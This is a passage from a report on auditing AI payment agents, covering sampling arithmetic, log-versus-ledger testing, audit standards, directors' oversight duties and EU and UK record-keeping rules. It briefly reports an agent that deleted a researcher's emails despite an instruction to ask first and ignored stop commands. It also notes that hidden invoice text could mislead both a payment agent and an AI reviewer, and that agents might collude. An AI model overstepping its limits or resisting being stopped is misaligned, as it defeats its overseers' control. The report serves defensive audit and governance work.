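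AS 1105 cites inspecting records for evidence of authorisation as an example of how to test a control. It also warns that asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works. The same caution should apply to asking the agent. If the manager says that she meant the agent to finish that morning's payments before she revoked the grant, the auditor should record her explanation and look for evidence from before 11:20 that this was her intention.

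### Why a sample misses rare violations

Auditors have long tested a few dozen items and drawn conclusions about the rest. This works fairly well for common errors, but a sample that small will usually miss rare ones.

Suppose a larger company's agents take 200,000 actions in a year, and 20 of them are unauthorised. An auditor picks 60 at random. The chance that a particular unauthorised action is not in the sample is 1 − 60/200,000, or 0.9997. The chance that all 20 are outside it is therefore about

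0.9997²⁰ = 0.994.

The sample has about a 0.6% chance of containing any of them, so an auditor would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs a sample large enough that all 20 would escape it only 5% of the time:

(1 − n/200,000)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives a sample size, n, of about 27,800, or nearly 14% of all the actions. Testing the sample at ten minutes per action would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

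A clean sample also doesn't rule out a large number of unauthorised actions. If 5% of actions were unauthorised, a random sample of 59 would contain none about 4.9% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. A clean sample of 59 therefore supports the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. For 200,000 actions, that means fewer than 10,000 were unauthorised, which is weak evidence for a company's claim that there were none.

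Picking out the riskiest actions can work much better for finding violations like payment 1932. An auditor might test every payment in the hour after somebody revoked a grant, or every first payment to a new account. However, AS 1105 does not let auditors project results from items selected this way to the whole population, so finding nothing among the riskiest payments doesn't give an error rate for the others.

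KPMG and IIA Singapore take a similar view for a different reason. They say retrospective sample testing is ill-suited to the speed and volatility of agents' work, and they prefer frequent monitoring with audit tools built into the system. The arithmetic supports their criticism of sampling, but it is a reason to test more actions, not necessarily to test them live. A monthly test of every payment would also have found payment 1932, though too late to stop it.

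### Testing every action

AS 1105 allows auditors to test a whole population, for example when they can automate the procedure effectively. They can do so for the October tests because the records share an identifier, the details are in separate fields, and the rule requires only comparisons of names, numbers and times. A short program can apply the rule to all 4,121 payments in minutes.

Most of the work is preparing the data. If the grant is a sentence in an email, or the bank and the authorization server use different identifiers, someone has to interpret each case.

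The auditor should also test the program, because a mistake in it could cause it to wrongly pass thousands of payments at once. One way is to copy the October records and plant known violations in the copy, such as an expired grant, a changed account and a deleted log entry. KPMG and IIA Singapore suggest a similar test for AI tools, using data known to contain exceptions. The auditor should record how many violations the program catches and how many good payments it flags.

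A person still has to judge some questions. A program can compare an invoice number with a purchase order, but it may not be able to tell whether the invoice is forged or whether the supplier did the work. It also can't settle what an ambiguous grant of authority was meant to allow, or whether an approver paid attention. The auditor can read a random sample of invoices, pick out others that look odd, and plant errors to see whether approvers catch them. If 59 randomly chosen invoices all prove genuine, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are forged, but can't say that none are.

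The report should state the two kinds of result separately, for example "we tested the grant for all 4,121 payments" and "we read 59 invoices". A reader who sees only "we tested October's payments" may assume that an auditor read every invoice.

### Investigating the exceptions

The program clears 4,086 payments and flags 35. Before treating any flag as a finding, the auditor looks for faults in the data.

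Twenty-two of the flags turn out to be false. In 15 cases, the authorization server's clock was 40 seconds ahead of the bank's, so a new grant seemed to start just after the payment it covered. In the other seven, a supplier had changed its name after a merger, and the two systems listed it under different names. The auditor corrects both problems and reruns the whole test, in case the same faults had let a bad payment through.

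Nine payments violated the policy. The agent made six of them, including payment 1932, after the manager revoked its grant for one department's suppliers. These went through because the payment service checked only each token's expiry time, and the agent's token was valid for another hour. The other three went out early one Monday, before that day's sanctions check, so they relied on Friday's.

The last four, including payment 2764, are undecidable because of the network fault. They include both payments that the harness failed to log.

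The nine violations therefore have two causes, which matter more to the company than the number of violations. If the payment service had checked each token with the authorization server, or had received notice of revocations, it could have refused all six late payments. Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should work with management to identify root causes where possible. AS 1105 requires external auditors to do further work when evidence from different sources is inconsistent.

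The report should say that the records contradict the claim, and then give the numbers that put this in proportion:

- 4,108 payments met the policy.
- Nine did not, or about 0.2%, all of them to genuine suppliers.
- Four are undecidable, for want of one log.
- One agent has working bank credentials and no owner.

The audit report should name the policy version, the dates, who wrote each record and anything the auditor could not obtain. Directors need a shorter version, but the auditor should keep the full test sheet so a colleague can repeat the work. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion should sign it, even if AI did much of the testing.

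A random sample of 60 of the 4,121 payments would probably have missed all nine violations, because the chance of it including even one was only about 12%.

### Where the standards stop

No professional standard cited here sets out a complete test for an agent's action, so the auditor has to assemble one from general rules and guidance.

The IIA's standards require internal auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient, but auditors have to work out what this means for a harness's log. The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) offers guidance on AI risks, governance and controls across an organisation, which is useful for planning but much broader than one payment. According to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), the IIA has since added questionnaires for management, risk teams, audit committees and boards.

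The IIA issues Topical Requirements, which set the minimum that auditors must cover when they give assurance on a subject. Early this year, the accounting firm UHY (2026) listed four that had been issued or were on the way, covering cybersecurity, organisational resilience, third parties and organisational behaviour. None is about AI, though an audit of a payment agent could easily involve the requirements on cybersecurity and third parties.

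ISACA updated ITAF, its framework for IT auditors, in February 2026, and says the new fifth edition adds guidance on auditing AI. But ISACA's article on agents still leaves open which logs are sufficient and whether auditors need a full trace of an agent's reasoning. ISACA also advertised a May webinar on "the six risk areas current audit frameworks miss" in agents' transactions.

The rules for external auditors are changing slowly. Svetlana Gadzhieva, a committee member at CalCPA, California's society of accountants, explains in an article published by the society that the PCAOB's latest amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically. AS 1105 does not mention AI agents.

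The IAASB is revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard setter, summarises the August draft. Under the draft, auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable; they currently only have to consider this. They would judge which of five attributes of reliability matter for a particular test: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to test the controls that keep the information reliable or check the information another way.

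This would suit agents' records well. Completeness and authenticity matter most for a harness's log, and the auditor could check both by comparing the log with the bank's ledger. But the draft does not say so. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board chose principles over rules for particular technologies because technology changes so fast. That is reasonable for a standard that may last a decade, though it leaves each audit firm to decide what a good agent log looks like.

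Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB (2026) work plan targets the last quarter of 2027 for final standards. These would apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so they would not take effect in practice before 2029.

Accountants have begun to offer assurance on agents. The American Institute of CPAs has partnered on what the Journal of Accountancy calls a first-of-its-kind assurance certification for AI systems and agents. A buyer should check whether such a certificate covers individual actions or only the system.

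### Records that suppliers hold

The company in the example holds most of its own records. If a supplier ran the agent instead, the auditor would depend on the contract to get the harness's log.

Since 15 September 2026, the IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025) has required internal auditors who give assurance on how an organisation manages its suppliers to assess a set minimum of governance, risk management and controls. It does not give auditors access to a supplier's logs, but the assessment is a good time to ask whether the company can get those logs.

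A useful contract would list the fields in the agent's log, how long the supplier keeps the records, their format, and how many days the supplier has to deliver them. A general right to "audit" or to receive "reasonable cooperation" may not help much when somebody needs a single log entry from months earlier. The contract would also allow the company's auditor, and perhaps its regulator, to receive the records directly. It should cover the supplier's own suppliers, including the model provider, and what happens to the logs when the contract ends.

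The auditor can test these rights before a dispute by asking the supplier for everything it holds on one ordinary payment, then recording what arrives and how long it takes. If the supplier sends only a screenshot of a dashboard, the company still has time to negotiate.

The auditor should check the supplier's log against the bank's ledger, just as they would the company's own log. The model provider's copies can also help, though they may be incomplete. Under AS 1105, auditors should consider how a third party's restrictions or disclaimers affect the evidence it provides. If a supplier offers its logs "for information only", the auditor should find out why before relying on them.

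If the supplier refuses, the payments that depend on its records stay undecidable. The auditor should report the refusal separately and shouldn't accept the supplier's written assurance in place of the records.

### Independence and skills

KPMG and IIA Singapore want internal auditors involved while a company is still designing an agent. This is clearly right as far as evidence is concerned, because the company can't go back and add a missing identifier to past payments. But an auditor who helps design a control may later have to judge it.

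Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should wait at least 12 months before giving assurance on an activity they were responsible for. An auditor can tell the design team that every payment needs a grant reference without taking responsibility for the agent, but an auditor who runs the daily match between log and ledger for management is taking on management's responsibility. If internal audit builds that match, management should take it over and someone else should audit it.

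Skills are a more common obstacle. The October audit needs someone who understands payments and, probably, a second person who can join four large files and knows how tokens and revocations work. KPMG and IIA Singapore suggest seconding data scientists to the audit team, which could work well as long as they don't come straight from the team that built the agent. The IIA offers courses and a certificate on AI, but much of the material is about using AI in audit work, which is a different skill from tracing an agent's authority.

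### Using AI to read the logs

AI can save an auditor a lot of reading by summarising long messages, sorting exceptions by likely cause and suggesting which invoices look odd. The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, published in August to help with this sort of work, reminds auditors that they remain responsible for how they use AI.

An ordinary program, not an AI model, should decide whether the grants and payments match, because it can do this exactly and will give the same answer each time. AI models also miss many altered log entries, even when they look for them.

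An AI auditor may share the agent's weaknesses. If hidden text in an invoice misled the payment agent, that text is probably also in the log, where it could mislead another copy of the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor and the agent share, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

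They calculate what might happen when an internal team uses a second agent, built on the same model family, to check a procurement agent. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, so it would catch only about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. The audit then brings to light

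0.6 × 0.099 ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9% of the faults from hidden instructions or duplicate invoices. It would detect none of the cases in which an operator rewrote the log or the two agents colluded. With a model from another vendor, fixed rules for matching invoices and strongly protected records, the same internal team would report 52% to 60%, depending on the fault.

These results come from a model with assumed inputs, not from real audits, and they depend mostly on the 90% figure. The direction is plausible, though. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore help less than expected, and an auditor would usually do better to add a fixed rule or a record from another writer. If a supplier won't disclose which model its agent uses, the auditor should assume it might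 be the same as the reviewer's.

Auditors must also be able to explain what their AI did. Gadzhieva reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. The missing documentation was a deficiency even if the AI was right. She adds that an AI-generated list of exceptions is not sufficient evidence on its own. An internal auditor should keep the model's version, the instructions, the input, the output and a note of what a person checked.

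On 11 November 2026, the IAASB published the first of four planned guides on managing the quality of AI tools in audits, according to *International News*, a page from ISCA, Singapore's institute of accountants.

### How ready audit functions are

The available evidence suggests that many audit functions are not ready for this work, but most of it is indirect.

In the Internal Audit Foundation's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026), only four in ten of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America thought their functions were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI. Detecting an outsider's deepfake is a different problem from checking a company's own payment agent, so the figure can't simply be applied to audits of agents. It also measures the leaders' confidence, and some who thought their functions were prepared may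 be wrong.

KPMG and IIA Singapore report that, in a 2026 survey of risks in Singapore, concern about AI and digital disruption exceeded the attention internal audit gave it. The gap was much smaller for cybersecurity. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in finding a gap. But the IIA aimed its June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), partly at auditors with no agents on that year's audit plan, which suggests it expected many auditors to be in that position.

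None of this shows how many internal audit functions could trace one payment from the bank's ledger back to a valid grant. A head of internal audit can check their own function with fairly little effort by choosing a payment that an agent made last month, asking for every record on the test sheet, and noting how long each takes to arrive and which ones never do.

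## What a board should decide, ask and be shown

A board's job is to decide what authority agents may hold, and then to find out whether they stayed within it. Directors will not read the test sheets for 4,121 payments. The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that boards are letting software make decisions while keeping governance designed for human judgement, and that the real risk lies in how they set the limits of what they delegate.

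### Writing the schedule of authority

Most large companies have a schedule of delegated authority, which states who may sign contracts or spend money, and up to what amount. A board can add agents to it. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a white paper for directors and company secretaries, recommends that boards and executives approve a statement of authority for each agent. The statement would cover the decisions the agent may make, its financial and operational limits, what it must escalate and which decisions stay with people.

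Two rows of the invented company's schedule might read:

| Action | Limit for the agent | Approver | Evidence required | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier's invoice | £50,000 per invoice and £100,000 per supplier per day, until 31 March | The finance director grants the authority. For each payment above £20,000, a manager with authority for that amount, who did not request it, also approves the details. | Account number read from the supplier file after any approval; sanctions check within the past 24 hours | Anyone in the finance team, or the IT duty desk at night |
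| Change a supplier's bank details | None: people only | Two members of the supplier team | A call to the supplier on a number already on file | Not applicable |

The finance director can grant the £50,000 limit, but the accounts-payable manager, who can approve only up to £20,000, cannot. Somebody must renew the authority when it reaches its end date, and the renewal is a good time to check whether the agent's role has changed since it was approved.

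The second row matters as much as the first. Evans and colleagues advise boards to agree "bright lines", things that agents must never do alone, such as irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. They note that an agent with authority to book travel may also have technical access to approve expenses. If the schedule lists only what the agent is allowed to do, nobody might notice what else it can do. They also want anyone, even without specialist knowledge, to be able to stop an agent, and they want companies to test this as they would any other emergency plan.

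The board can set the highest limits and the absolute prohibitions, decide which kinds of action need a row, and leave executives to write the rest. Someone should keep every old version of the record for later audits. Buiting (2026), in a master's thesis, designed a versioned record of this kind and checked it with practitioners. The design was coherent, but it depended on arrangements that organisations often had only partly in place.

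In its case study for the white paper, SEEK, an online jobs company, calls deploying an agent "an act of delegation, not a technology adoption". This is a helpful way to think about the schedule, but delegating to an agent may carry a different legal risk from delegating to a person. According to the paper's legal chapter, Australian law is likely to treat a company's agents as part of its IT systems. If so, the company could not avoid responsibility for an agent that exceeded its limits, as it sometimes can for a rogue employee. A good schedule may help to show that the directors took care, but it probably won't protect the company from claims by a supplier or customer who lost money.

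The paper has no legal force, and its sponsors sell governance software and advice. It recommends that companies prioritise an agent's written chain of thought when auditing its actions. This is weak evidence, so a board would do better to spend its money on collecting tool results and records that the agent does not control.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and lawyers elsewhere follow its courts closely. The leading case on directors' duty of oversight is *Caremark*, decided in 1996. According to The Corporate Governance Advisor (2019), directors can breach this duty by making no attempt to set up a reasonable system of information and reporting, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, shareholders essentially have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

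In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Managers reported to the board on operations in general and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that such a discretionary system was not enough where compliance was "essential and mission critical". The court also rejected an argument based on the company's compliance with regulations because, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, nominal compliance did not imply that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The case went to trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a result in the directors' favour as very likely, though their testimony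 about the reporting system had surprised the court.

Executives owe this duty too. In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that McDonald's head of human resources had consciously ignored red flags about sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). An officer must try in good faith to set up information systems within their own area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. In March the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors (Goodwin, 2023). By analogy, a finance director who learned that the payment service was accepting revoked grants and kept quiet might be more exposed to liability than a board that never heard of it.

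The latest major court decision on board oversight gives directors considerable room for judgement. A door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024 because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued the directors and officers, citing dozens of alleged red flags in reports to the board, but the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, explain that the judge saw the many reports as evidence that directors were doing their job. A red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The judge distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. For example, a late payment run is a business risk, but paying a firm on a sanctions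 list may be illegal.

The workers had also made no record of removing the bolts. A company's reporting can therefore satisfy a court even when the one record that would have revealed the danger is missing.

None of these cases involved an AI agent. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. A Chancery ruling that spring concerned AI, but it dealt with false claims made to investors about a product (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). It is also unclear whether a court would consider a payment agent mission critical. It probably isn't at a furniture maker, but it may well be at a company whose business is moving other people's money.

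### Directors' duties in Australia

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with reasonable care and diligence. This duty is easier to breach than the *Caremark* duty, because a breach can be proved without showing bad faith. But the main recent case, *ASIC v Bekier*, shows that directors can still rely heavily on managers.

The regulator, ASIC, sued the directors and several executives of Star, a casino company, over money-laundering and other risks. In March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, partly by failing to pass serious matters to the board. It cleared all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). In June the court fined the two executives A$700,000 and A$400,000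 and disqualified them for six and seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). Both are appealing against the findings.

Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes the court's test, which lets directors rely on management's information without checking it unless they know, or with due care should have known, that something is wrong. The court expected "a level of scrutiny as befits supervision", not the detail needed to run operations. It also warned against judging directors by what became obvious later.

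The judgment mentions AI only as a tool that directors use to summarise their papers. The court did not object to this use as long as it doesn't replace directors' own reading and judgement. According to IDM, a trade news site, Australian courts have not yet tested liability for what AI agents do.

### When a general assurance is enough

A director could reasonably object that the law already allows boards to accept general assurances. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the company selected them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. The *Bekier* test allows Australian directors similar reliance.

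This objection is largely right about the law. A director who has read a clean SOC 2 report, and heard from the finance director that the payment agent works well, has probably done enough if nothing suggests otherwise. But that reliance could become unreasonable in several ways. These are inferences from the statute and from cases about other risks, since no court in the rulings described here has confirmed them for agents.

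One problem is that the assurance may not cover what the board needs to know, as when a director cites an AI management certificate as proof that the agent's grants of authority were in force in October. The Blue Bell directors had much the same problem when they relied on regulatory compliance in place of a monitoring system.

Another is that the director already knows of a problem. Once the October audit has shown that agents can keep making payments for up to an hour after a manager revokes their authority, the director can no longer justify relying on a vendor's statement that access controls are effective. The director may also learn of a problem from an assurance report. Part of the case against Star's chief executive was that he failed to deal properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in the company's money-laundering controls.

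The source of the figures also matters, because Section 141(e) lists records and people. An agent's log may well be a company record, but an agent is not an officer or employee, and it is hard to see where its summary of its own conduct would fit. The company can avoid the question by having a named officer or the head of internal audit present the figures and answer for them.

Finally, managers may be choosing what the board hears. If they report on the agent only when they think something is worth mentioning, the board has the same arrangement that failed at Blue Bell. Requiring them to report the same measures every quarter, whether the news is good or bad, removes that choice.

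### A one-page report

The report should be short. In *Bekier*, Justice Lee complained that the modern board pack had grown into "an electronic publishing project", a remark that AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes, but he did not accept its length as an excuse for not reading it. One page is enough for the October audit, with the results of an invented emergency drill added:

| Payment agents, October 2026 | Result |
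|---|---|
| Payments the bank accepted | 4,121 |
| Supported: the records show that the payment met the policy | 4,108 (99.7%) |
| Contradicted: the records show that it did not | 9 (0.2%) |
| Undecidable: a necessary record is missing | 4 (0.1%) |
| Expired authorities found: permissions that should have ended but still worked | 2 |
| Time to stop the agents, in a drill | 4 minutes to halt the software; 58 minutes until their last token expired |

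A few lines below the table would give the causes, the remedies and the person responsible for each. The two expired authorities are the grant that the manager revoked and the trial agent's bank credentials. The page should also name the policy version and the source of each count, because any of these figures can be misleading.

The number of agents' payments should come from the bank. It doesn't show how large they are, because a payment of £45,000 counts the same as one of £45. A fall in the number can also be a bad sign, because if staff start lending agents their own logins, those payments will look like human ones and won't be counted.

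Loosening the policy raises the share of payments that count as supported. If the company dropped the sanctions check, three of October's nine violations would disappear even though the agents had behaved the same way. Directors therefore need to see any policy change since the last report. Even when 99.7% of payments are supported, the rest could include the largest of the month.

A rise in contradicted payments may only mean that auditing has improved. A company that switches from testing a sample of 60 payments to testing all of them could easily go from finding no violations to finding nine. If the board treats that as a failure by management, managers will have a reason to prefer samples. The count also gives equal weight to a payment that relied on Friday's sanctions check and a payment to a fraudster, so the page should describe the worst case.

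Undecidable payments look harmless, but some may be violations, so October's true number of violations is between 9 and 13. If the company had lost the records for 400 payments that looked fine, the page would still show nine contradicted payments, but the true number of violations could be as high as 409. The board should therefore always see the number of contradicted payments together with the number of undecidable ones.

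A low number of expired authorities may mean that the search was limited, so the page should state how many permissions the auditor checked and where the list of permissions came from.

The time to stop the agents depends on whether "stop" means halting the software or making copied tokens unusable. In the drill, staff halted the software in four minutes, but anyone who had copied a token could have used it for most of an hour. At October's pace, the agents make about 23 payments in a working hour. Neither stopping time includes how long it takes somebody to notice a problem, and a real emergency on a Saturday night will probably take longer to stop than a drill at eleven on a Tuesday.

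The stop control must also work without the agent's cooperation, so a board shouldn't accept a message to the agent as that control. The Governance Institute of Australia describes an agent, built with a tool called OpenClaw, that deleted a security researcher's emails despite an instruction to ask first. The agent did not respond to commands to stop, and the researcher had to shut down the process by hand.

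With this page in front of them, directors could ask:

- Who produced these figures, and does that person report to whoever runs the agents?
- Which agents can spend money but are not in the figures?
- Why did a revoked permission still work, and when will it stop working?
- What would have to go wrong for this page to look the same?

The minutes should record the answers. The court in *Bekier* relied heavily on signed minutes to establish what directors knew. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that documents a company produces only after an incident are less persuasive to a regulator or court.

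### Are single actions the board's business?

Many directors would say that checking individual payments is management's work, and they are right that a board shouldn't approve the £48,000 payment or argue over whether it was due. A director who did so would be doing operational work, and would find it harder to challenge management about the result.

But every figure on the page is a count of verdicts on single actions. The board needs those verdicts to learn whether agents kept to the schedule, and internal audit can reach them without involving directors. The Governance Institute goes a little further and wants boards to oversee the sampling of live decisions. Internal audit could sensibly attach one fully traced payment to each quarterly report, chosen by the auditor and not by the team that runs the agents. Directors couldn't estimate an error rate from one payment, but they would see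 whether the company can connect a payment to a valid grant at all, and which records nobody could find.

If an agent crosses one of the board's bright lines, directors should hear about it even if no money was lost. The six payments made after a manager revoked the grant all went to genuine suppliers, but they show that a control the board relied on did not work.

Not asking for this page looks riskier for a board than asking for it, particularly where agents do work that the company depends on. Detailed reports can create liability, since a board that has seen a red flag has to respond to it, so a board that asks for the page must be ready to act on it. But when Boeing shareholders tried to use the depth of the board's reporting against its directors, the judge warned that their theory could turn a best practice into evidence of disloyalty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark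 Claims* (2026) advises boards to record, at the time, how they engaged with the risks reported to them.

### What boards receive now

Surveys provide some evidence that boards discuss AI, but little about what boards are shown. KPMG surveyed more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, and 11% said that their organisations were turning AI into measurable results at scale. Of that group, over 80% reported having the overall governance to manage AI risk at scale, including board-level coverage of AI, according to A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026). The 80% figure is self-reported and covers only the leaders who reported the most success with AI. "Coverage" could mean anything from a quarterly report with figures to a single presentation on strategy.

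Companies may be deploying agents faster than boards are receiving reports on them. The Governance Institute cites an international study in which 60% of Australian respondents said they were already deploying agents. In Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), a former deputy chief auditor of IBM writes that most boards can't answer essential audit questions about how their AI systems make decisions. This is the auditor's opinion, and the article gives no survey figure for it.

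None of these figures shows how many boards learn whether agents acted within their authority, or how many could find out if they asked. A survey could settle this by asking whether the board's last report on agents included a count of unauthorised actions, and who did the counting.

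## What regulators require and what they can demand to see

Regulators can often order people to hand over records, but this only helps if the records were kept. To establish that the £48,000 payment was authorised and based on current information, a regulator therefore needs a law requiring someone to keep the right records, as well as the power to obtain them.

Ordinary company law already requires some of these records. In the UK, section 386 of the Companies Act 2006 makes every company keep accounting records that show and explain its transactions, including day-to-day entries of how much it spends and on what. These would show that £48,000 went to a supplier for an invoice, but not necessarily who set the agent's limit, whether a manager had withdrawn its grant, or when the agent last read the supplier file.

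Regulators have published a lot about AI agents in the past year, but most of it is guidance rather than binding rules. Guidance describes what a regulator would like to see or how it interprets its own rules. Breaking a binding rule can lead to a penalty, but a firm can usually depart from guidance if it meets the underlying rule another way.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act is binding and has specific rules on logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A separate high-risk group is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

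An agent that pays a company's suppliers would not normally belong to either group, but an agent that ranks job applicants usually would. A company could therefore have to give regulators logs from its recruitment agent but not from its payment agent. The classification depends mainly on the system's purpose, and hardly at all on how much it can do on its own.

The duties do not apply yet, even for high-risk systems. In July, the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's reproduction of *Article 12*.

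Four articles of the Act matter most to an overseer. In the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What it leaves open about a single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | Which details each entry contains |
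| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Whether anybody did so in this case |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | What is in logs that somebody else controls |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Who gave the agent its authority, and whether they had the power to |

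Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out three purposes for the logs under Article 12. They should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. These purposes mostly concern product safety, so a log could serve all three without referring to a grant of authority.

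The Act also doesn't specify what data most systems must record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces. For these systems, Article 12(3) requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor reviewing an agent's payment wants similar information about what the agent relied on, when, and who checked it.

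Some vendors read more into the rule. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) argues that scheduled exports and captures triggered by a person do not count as automatic recording, and that logs must start when the system is deployed. FireTail sells AI security software, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but this one is sensible because a log that a person has to switch on can easily be off when it is needed. Even on this reading, the system could write the only log of its own actions, because the Act does not require a second writer.

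The duty to keep logs is limited too. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant complains after nine months, the log may be gone. Providers and deployers also only have to keep logs under their own control, so a company that uses a vendor's agent should settle in the contract who controls which log.

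Article 21 requires a provider to give the competent authority access to the logs the provider still controls, if the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities.

The four articles help even less with the second question, whether the information was current. The closest duty is in Article 26, which requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Representativeness is a useful test for thousands of job applications but makes little sense for one supplier's account number, which may have changed at 09:20.

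Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated as a draft in 2025, covers logging by AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A system that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal, and an international standard does not have this effect on its own. A vendor that says its logs follow either document is therefore describing voluntary practice. A buyer should ask which draft the vendor followed and whether the log contains the grant.

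The AI Act would therefore give an EU regulator little evidence about the £48,000 payment, even after December 2027. The regulator would have to rely on the company's accounts, the bank's records and whatever else the company had chosen to keep.

### The UK's existing duties

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. But if the company in the example is a financial firm that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises, the FCA can require it to produce documents and information under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and can obtain a report on it from an independent expert under section 166. Together, these powers would cover nearly everything on an internal auditor's test sheet.

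The duty to keep records is vaguer. The FCA's rules require many firms to keep orderly records of their business and transactions, sufficient for the regulator to monitor whether they comply. A firm that has not recorded what authority it gave its agents could argue that its records were sufficient before anybody used an agent and still are. The FCA might well win that argument, but it still could not see the records, because the firm never made them.

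Named individuals are also responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the FCA can act against a manager if the firm broke a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, examines how well this works as AI takes over more of the job. It describes five roles for the human, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches while AI acts within limits. The regime works well for the first three roles but becomes more complicated in the fourth, where the human only approves what AI has prepared. In the fifth, where the human only observes, the firm will probably find it hard to produce evidence of "meaningful human control".

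The invented company's schedule of authority uses the last two roles. A manager approves each payment above £20,000, while smaller invoices are paid without anyone checking them. The £48,000 payment is therefore an easier case for a regulator than the hundreds of payments under £20,000.

Taking reasonable steps also doesn't ensure that an agent has a valid grant of authority for everything it does. A finance director could set sensible limits, test the stop control and commission regular audits, and the agent could still make a payment when a manager had revoked its authority an hour earlier. The director might have a good defence, but the payment would be unauthorised.

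The Mills review addresses the payment more directly in an annex on delegation. It argues that the question in future will be whether a firm can show that an action fell within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority", which is close to the second, third and fourth conditions for valid authorisation. The review finds that the UK currently does not define an agent's identity, has no register of the organisations that operate agents, and has no standard way for consumers to delegate financial decisions to an agent. A bank may be unable to tell an agent from an impostor.

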